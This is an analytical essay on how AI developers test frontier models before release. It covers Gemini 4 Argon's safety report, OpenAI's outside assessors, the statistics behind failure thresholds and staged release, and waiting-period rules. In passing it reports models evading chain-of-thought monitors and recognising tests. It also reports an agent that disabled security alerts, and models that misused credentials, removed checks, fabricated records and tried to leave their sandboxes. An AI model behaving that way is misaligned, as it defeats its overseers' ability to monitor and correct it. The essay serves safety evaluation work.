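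Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon than developers usually do. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the company said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being and restrict who could use it. In October, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has a section on "loss of control", the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system.

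In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that, according to the shorter model card, the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds". That phrase gives neither the thresholds nor the results. He also objects that Google compares Argon with one earlier model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. A company can make almost any detected failure rate look like progress if it chooses the comparison after seeing the results.

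For the gravest risks, Google relies on an overall assessment. It says it can't rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching three of the company's capability levels. Two concern help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The third, called stealth and situational awareness, concerns a model's potential to undermine or evade human oversight. In response, Google added safeguards, including a system for monitoring agents.

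Redwood Research argued in November 2026 that the Gemini 4 reports do not show that the risk of losing control is low. The published findings make this criticism hard to dismiss. A developer can argue that a model cannot escape control, that it is not inclined to, or that monitors would catch it. Google's own finding on stealth weakens the first argument. The second relies on tests, and thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

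The argument from monitoring depends partly on reading the model's chain of thought, which Google considers one of its most effective techniques. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. That drop in performance protects against some kinds of sabotage, because a model that has to hide its reasoning may fail at anything difficult, but it offers less protection against simple harmful actions.

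Failing to show that the risk is low does not show that it is high. thezvi is not greatly alarmed by the reports, and he considers the three main developers' practical decisions reasonable so far. He objects that all three increasingly run a variety of tests and then decide how the results look, without committing to anything in advance. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails badly in one without it. An outsider who has only the published report can't easily tell whether the company that wrote it has such a culture.

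### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators access to the company's systems similar to that of an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will do this work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give their own accounts of the terms, and thezvi quotes further details.

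| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on models used only internally |
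| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's task comes closest to measuring missed failures. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and it will have the monitoring records for the same training run. If it searches before looking at those records, it could then count how many of the failures it found also appear in them. That would give an estimate of the monitors' sensitivity, but the estimate would be too high if METR and the monitors tended to miss the same failures.

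Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three are much more convincing if the fourth is true, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if it could not have been detected.

The agreements give assessors much less access than an employee has. METR's study is narrower than the one it had proposed. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. The magazine's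 parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics make similar points. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots.

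OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Under the terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain publicly how any restriction affected its conclusions, so readers should be able to tell whether it looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

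Three recently fired OpenAI safety researchers argue that the arrangement still makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Access alone won't solve the problem, because assessors also have limited time and imperfect tools. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. An assessor that relies on such agents also needs to measure how reliably they detect failures, for instance by planting known failures in the records they search.

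OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second study, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release a model, which the company's published rules leave largely to judgement.

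## Setting a threshold and deciding when to relax restrictions

A limit copied from the last model's results can show only whether the new model is worse. For the limit to protect users, a developer has to decide how much harm it will accept and use that to work out which tests it needs.

### From tolerated harm to a number of tests

The developer sorts failures into classes by severity. For each class it chooses T, the number of failures it will tolerate in the next stage of deployment, and divides by the exposure N to get the highest acceptable true rate, T/N. By the rule of three, n tests without a detected failure put the detected rate below 3/n at 95% confidence. If testing reveals only a share s of real failures, the true rate is below 3/(sn). Setting this equal to T/N gives the number of clean tests required:

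n = 3N / (sT)

The sensitivity s has to describe the whole test, not just the grader. In the example of a model with 100 failures per million, the tests could reproduce 60% of the failures and the grader recognised 75% of those, so s was 45%.

The table assumes 10 million uses and 50% sensitivity. The tolerances are invented.

| Class of failure | Tolerated failures | Highest acceptable true rate | Clean tests needed |
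|---|---|---|---|
| A clumsy or mildly offensive answer | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 |
| A false claim to have finished a task | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Deletion of a user's files | 10 | 1 in a million | 6 million |
| Sabotage of a safety system | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 60 million |

For sabotage, the developer would need six times as many tests as the model will have uses. Even with perfect tests, the developer would need 30 million. At 50% sensitivity, a developer that tolerates fewer than six failures needs more tests than the model will have uses.

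A tolerance of one failure leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to set the tolerance, T, at about 0.01 and run 6 billion tests without a failure.

The method works well for common, mild harms, because the developer can run enough tests to allow some failures instead of demanding none. Suppose it runs 100,000 tests for clumsy answers and people check every flagged answer. A model exactly at the limit would produce 50 confirmed failures on average, so the developer can accept up to 38 and still be 95% confident that the model is within the limit. A model with half the permitted failure rate would produce about 25 and almost always pass. A test that allows no failures rejects far more good models. To pass it 95% of the time, a model needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

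The developer also has to allow for uncertainty about s. If testers find eight of ten planted failures, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the true value could be much lower. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the two measurements gives a lower bound of 44% for s and raises the constant in the formula from 3 to 3.7. If the failure is falsely claiming to have finished a task, the requirement rises from 37,500 clean tests to about 83,000, which is still feasible. For covert sabotage, nobody has a good estimate of s, and if s is zero, no number of clean tests is enough.

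### Why a clean stage justifies so little expansion

In a staged release, early use serves as a test, but a stage with no detected failures can still be followed by many failures in the next. Suppose a model completes 90,000 uses without a detected failure, under a monitor that catches half of all failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 15,000. If the developer then opens the model to another 900,000 uses, it should allow for up to about 60 failures. At that rate, about three failures would already have gone unnoticed in the first stage.

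The size of the first stage doesn't affect this result. If the next stage is g times as large as the clean record, the bound is 3g/s failures, which is 60 for any tenfold expansion at 50% sensitivity. A developer that multiplies access by ten after every clean stage therefore faces the same bound each time. To keep the bound at one failure at that sensitivity, each new stage could be only a sixth as large as the whole record so far. The record would then take 31 clean stages to grow from 90,000 uses to 10 million.

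Even this assumes that later users resemble earlier ones and that the monitor keeps working equally well. Early users are often employees or selected customers, who use the model for a narrower range of tasks. The model may also affect the monitor. OpenAI disclosed that one agent, told by a user not to send Slack messages, disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications. A similar misunderstanding during a stage would lower the detected rate, which the developer might take as a reason to expand.

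In ordinary software, companies use staged release mainly to limit how many people a fault affects. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends phased releases for this purpose, and Microsoft describes widening the audience for a release as it proves reliable in production. Companies can follow these practices without first showing that no faults remain, but someone has to notice a fault while few customers are affected.

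### Other grounds for expansion

If statistics can't justify the next stage, the developer can look for other reasons to think the harm will be small.

One is that it can reverse the release quickly. Suppose the model is used 900,000 times a day and fails once in 15,000 uses, or 60 times a day. If a monitor catches half of the failures, an average of two will have happened by the first alert. The developer should then expect 0.4 more failures if it can restore the old model within ten minutes, but 60 more if restoration takes 24 hours, as it did with the GPT-4o update. Customers of Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, told the company that interruptions became more disruptive after about ten minutes, so it set a goal of shortening the time that a bad update affects them. But restoring an old model can't recover leaked data, and a developer won't begin a reversal for a failure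 it hasn't recognised.

Limiting the damage a failure can do helps even when nobody detects the failure. An agent with read-only access can't delete files, and a spending cap limits the loss from a mistaken purchase. Such limits can move a failure into a milder class. If reliable backups make the deletion of a user's files an hour's inconvenience instead of a permanent loss, the developer might tolerate 1,000 deletions instead of ten. The number of clean tests needed then falls from 6 million to 60,000. Improving a grader that already catches half of all failures wouldn't save as many tests.

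Increasing the sensitivity of monitoring helps most when sensitivity is low. Raising it from 5% to 50% cuts the bound on failures by a factor of ten, while raising it from 50% to 100% only halves the bound, from 60 to 30 in the staged-release example.

Experience with earlier models can also count as evidence, although under conservative Bayesian inference it carries only modest weight unless the assessor was already nearly certain. This evidence is weakest when a new model is much more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

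### Late warnings about dangerous capabilities

A limit on damage holds only while the model can't get round it, so the developer also has to know what the model can do. Capability tests can detect dangerous capabilities late, too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assign each level a detection rate r, which is high where evaluators have good tests. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects the capability. If the AI system has really reached level y, the probability that the tests miss its crossing of a threshold y* is

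exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

Imperfect testing produces two kinds of error. Bias is the average gap between the estimated level of danger and the true level. Lag is how much further progress happens before the tests show that the system has crossed the threshold.

Bova and colleagues compare tests with detection rates of 2 and 0.5. The threshold is at level 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. The expected lag is 0.5 steps with the better tests and 1.5 with the weaker ones. The bias settles near 1/r, where r is the detection rate, so it is about half a level with the better tests and two levels with the weaker ones. The weaker tests have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether, which is low because the system has five more levels in which to trigger a test.

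The chance of missing the crossing is much higher if good testing stops soon after the threshold. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, for example, the chance with the weaker tests becomes exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 40%. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, the chance can exceed 80% with either set of tests. Testing only for extreme danger doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators then badly underestimate the system before it reaches the threshold and may be unprepared when it does.

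The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms and treats danger as a single quantity. Its practical lesson still seems sound. A developer should set the capability threshold well below the level at which harm becomes likely, and have harder tests ready for capabilities above it. A lower threshold gives the tests more chances to detect that an AI system has crossed it before harm becomes likely.

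Bova and colleagues expect competition to make both errors worse, because companies put their resources into releasing models sooner. They also warn that staff under a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal. The developer would then treat the system as safer than it is, even though the warning came promptly.

### Searching for failures on purpose

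Adversarial probing is a deliberate search for inputs and situations that make a model fail. If probing makes a failure k times as frequent as it is in real use, the developer needs fewer tests by the same factor:

n = 3N / (ksT)

With k at 1,000, the 60 million tests for sabotage fall to 60,000. This is the most attractive way to reduce the number of tests, but k depends on the kind of failure and the search used to find it. Researchers can measure k for a failure they planted. If the planted behaviour occurs once in a million ordinary tasks and once in 1,000 probing tasks, k is 1,000. They can't measure it for a failure that nobody has thought of. For that failure, k might be 10,000, or it might be 1 if the search varies features of the task unrelated to the trigger, or less than 1 if the model recognises the probing and behaves better. A developer that assumed k was 1,000 and ran 60,000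 probes without seeing a failure would claim a bound of one failure in 10 million uses. If k was really 10, the correct bound would be 100 failures in 10 million uses.

In December 2026, OpenAI reported on the AI agents it uses as auditors. Besides the misused credentials, removed checks and fabricated records mentioned earlier, these agents found models trying to cross the boundary of a sandbox, the isolated space in which an agent works, to recover lost data.

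OpenAI uses such findings to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. When a finding exposes a gap in its fixed tests, the company confirms it and builds a new test, which it can use to compare models and try fixes.

But OpenAI gives no failure rates for the auditors' search, and a rate would mean little because it would depend on the auditor's skill and when it stops, as well as on the model. An auditor that succeeds on its 200th attempt has used the previous 199 to learn which changes bring the model closer to failure. Importance sampling avoids this problem because researchers know exactly how much they have changed the probability of each answer, which they don't know when an auditor keeps rewriting the task.

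A developer can use an example of a failure to estimate how often that failure occurs. It first identifies the conditions behind the failure, such as missing data together with a colleague's password left in a file. It then searches records of real use to see how often those conditions occur, and replays them to see how often the model misbehaves. If the conditions occur in one task in 20,000 and the model misbehaves in 10% of replays, the failure rate is about 1 in 200,000, or 50 failures in 10 million tasks. This estimate covers only the failure the auditors found, under the conditions the developer identified.

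A clean search, like a clean pre-release assessment, gives little reassurance until the developer has shown that it finds planted failures.

### What to require before lifting a restriction

If a restriction has always been in force, live records provide little evidence of how the agent would behave without it. The developer should therefore remove the restriction in an isolated copy of the system and test the agent there, actively searching for failures.

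The search plan should state in advance how much computing power, how many days and which tools testers will use, and which kinds of failure they will look for. Otherwise a team can stop when the launch date arrives and truthfully report that it found nothing. The plan should also call for extending the search if it is still finding new types of failure near the end of its budget, since more types probably remain.

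The people or agents doing the search should also be tested on planted failures, without being told where they are. To show at least 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence, they would have to find 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46. The live monitor that will watch the agent afterwards needs the same test. The planted failures should include kinds that the restriction currently prevents, because the ability to catch everyday mistakes is weak evidence of the ability to catch those.

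After each fix, the developer needs to run new tests and search for failures again with as much effort as before. OpenAI turns findings into a fixed set of tests, which show whether a known problem has returned, but a model can learn to pass those tests and still misbehave in slightly different situations.

A company uses an agent to prepare payments to suppliers, and a person approves each one. The company wants to drop approval for payments under £500. It expects 100,000 such payments in the next quarter, will tolerate 20 wrong ones and has checks that catch half of all errors. It first needs 30,000 proposed payments with no detected errors, counting any payment the approver rejects as an error. With that record, the upper bound on its losses is 20 payments of £500, or £10,000. If the checks turn out to catch only 5% of errors, the bound rises to £100,000, which the company may still be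 able to survive. If payments had no size limit, a single error could cost more than that, so the same record would not justify dropping approval. The company should also decide beforehand which event will make it reinstate approval.

### Comparing the proposed rules

We can compare five rules using the hypothetical model described earlier, which has 100 failures per million uses. The grader flags 45 of these failures, has a measured sensitivity of 75%, and never detects the one case of covert sabotage.

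| Rule | Evidence the developer has | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 50 detected failures per million | 45 detected | Release |
| No more than 50 failures per million after correction for sensitivity | 45 / 0.75 = 60 | Hold back |
| No case of sabotage | None recognised | Release |
| A minimum test period | Whatever the extra time reveals | Wait, then decide by some other rule |
| A safety case | No proof that the grader recognises sabotage | Hold back, if reviewers insist on that proof |

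A fixed ceiling on the detected rate is easy to apply and hard to dispute. It works best for common harms measured with the same tests and grader each time. The main objection is that a less sensitive grader makes a model easier to release.

Correcting for sensitivity removes that incentive, particularly if the developer has to use the lower bound on sensitivity, because better evidence about the grader then makes the rule easier to meet. This seems clearly better wherever a developer can make the measurements. But the correction covers only the kinds of failure used to measure the grader. In the example, the developer could train away some ordinary failures, bring the corrected figure below 50 and release the model without having removed the sabotage.

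Under a zero-tolerance rule for severe failures, one confirmed act of sabotage blocks the release, however well the model did on everything else. The rule has a good statistical basis, because a single case is strong evidence when tests are few and the failure is rare. The objection is that it rewards developers for not looking, since a company that searches hard will probably find something alarming in any capable model, and one that searches briefly will pass. The rule therefore has to require a minimum amount of searching. People also have to confirm each case, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in 100,000 would block almost every release after a million tests.

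#### A minimum test period

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule about time. Whenever a developer saves a version of a model, called a checkpoint, it would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, it could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Legislators would start the period at 10 days and might raise it to 90. The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

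Developers could keep training the same weights during the wait. annawang considered also stopping training of the next checkpoint but decided against it, partly because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

The case for this rule is strongest for failures that take time to appear. If an agent goes wrong only after its memory has built up for a month, ten days of testing won't show it, even with a million copies running in parallel. annawang suggests lengthening the period as models improve because of long tasks, memory and groups of agents. A fixed period also reduces the pressure to finish by a launch date. Anthropic partly blamed that pressure for what its 24-hour test of Mythos Preview missed.

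The rule applies before internal use because limits on public release do not restrict it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can cause unacceptable harm inside the company, and that even storing a powerful model's weights creates a risk of theft. OpenAI has since made an alignment evaluation mandatory before broader internal use of Astra, but this requirement does not set a minimum time.

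Developers have allowed very different amounts of time for testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI sometimes gave testers less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

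The main objection to a waiting period is that a developer can wait without learning anything, since ten days of rerunning old tests satisfies the rule as well as ten days of careful searching. The rule sets only a minimum wait, so it also needs to specify how much effort is required and how to judge the results.

Anthropic adopted a related rule on 30 November 2026 to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the difference to investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

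Anthropic's wait is meant mainly to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and it exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work, and that outsiders can't check whether it follows the rule. annawang's version partly answers this, because filing a hash lets an auditor confirm when the wait began and which weights it covers. To check what the company does with the model during the wait, the auditor would also need access to the company's usage records.

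#### A safety case

Of the five rules, only a safety case can combine failure rates, the results of searches, limits on damage and the speed of reversal. The developer must also write down assumptions that are hidden in a single rate, such as that two monitors are independent. OpenAI plans to make adversarial auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes one claim that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI, which is that strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring out attempts to subvert control. Supporting that claim in a safety case would require stating how strong the search was and what it would have found, neither of which a fixed ceiling would require.

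The objection to safety cases is that the company writing one wants it to succeed. Readers can miss a weak step in a long document, and it is hard to say in advance what would count as failure. Bova and colleagues add that companies may report risks only after applying their safeguards, so a poorly tested safeguard can make a dangerous system look harmless. Outside reviewers with the power to reject a safety case would help, as would fixed requirements that no argument can override. Because the most important evidence about severe harms isn't a failure rate, a safety case with those conditions still looks better than the alternatives for such harms.

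### The costs of delay and false alarms

Every stricter rule holds back some models that would have been fine. Users wait longer for a better product, and a company may lose ground to less careful competitors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic decided to put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial, because usually only a few months separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But according to The Straits Times, the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

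Repeated waiting periods may delay AI progress less than their length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI might come to improve itself. A 60-day wait for each new model delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Waiting periods would therefore allow time for testing with fairly little delay to progress, but they would do less for someone who wants to slow the whole industry. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Both conclusions depend on a speculative forecast.

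Some delays can add to the danger. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back only the public release while development and internal use continue. The company's systems then move further ahead of what the public can see, and outsiders have less chance to notice problems. A threshold that applies only at public release has this weakness, and it also encourages staff to gather evidence in a hurry as a launch approaches.

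Whether it is worth risking a false alarm depends on how much harm a bad release would do. Let D be the harm from delaying a sound model and L the harm from releasing a bad one. Holding a model back is worthwhile if the probability that it is bad exceeds D / (D + L). If the two harms are equal, this threshold is 50%. If a bad release does 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, the threshold is about 0.1%.

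Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are bad, and an assessment catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of the sound ones. It flags 45 bad models and 190 sound ones, so about four in five alarms are false. Staff may start to ignore alarms as a result, even though a flagged model has a 19% chance of being bad, far above the 0.1% threshold. Of the 765 models that pass, five are bad, or about 0.65%. That is also above the threshold, so for a harm this severe, passing the assessment would not be enough to justify release. The developer would need a more reliable assessment, or would have to limit what the model can do until a bad release would do no more than about 150 times as much harm as a delay.
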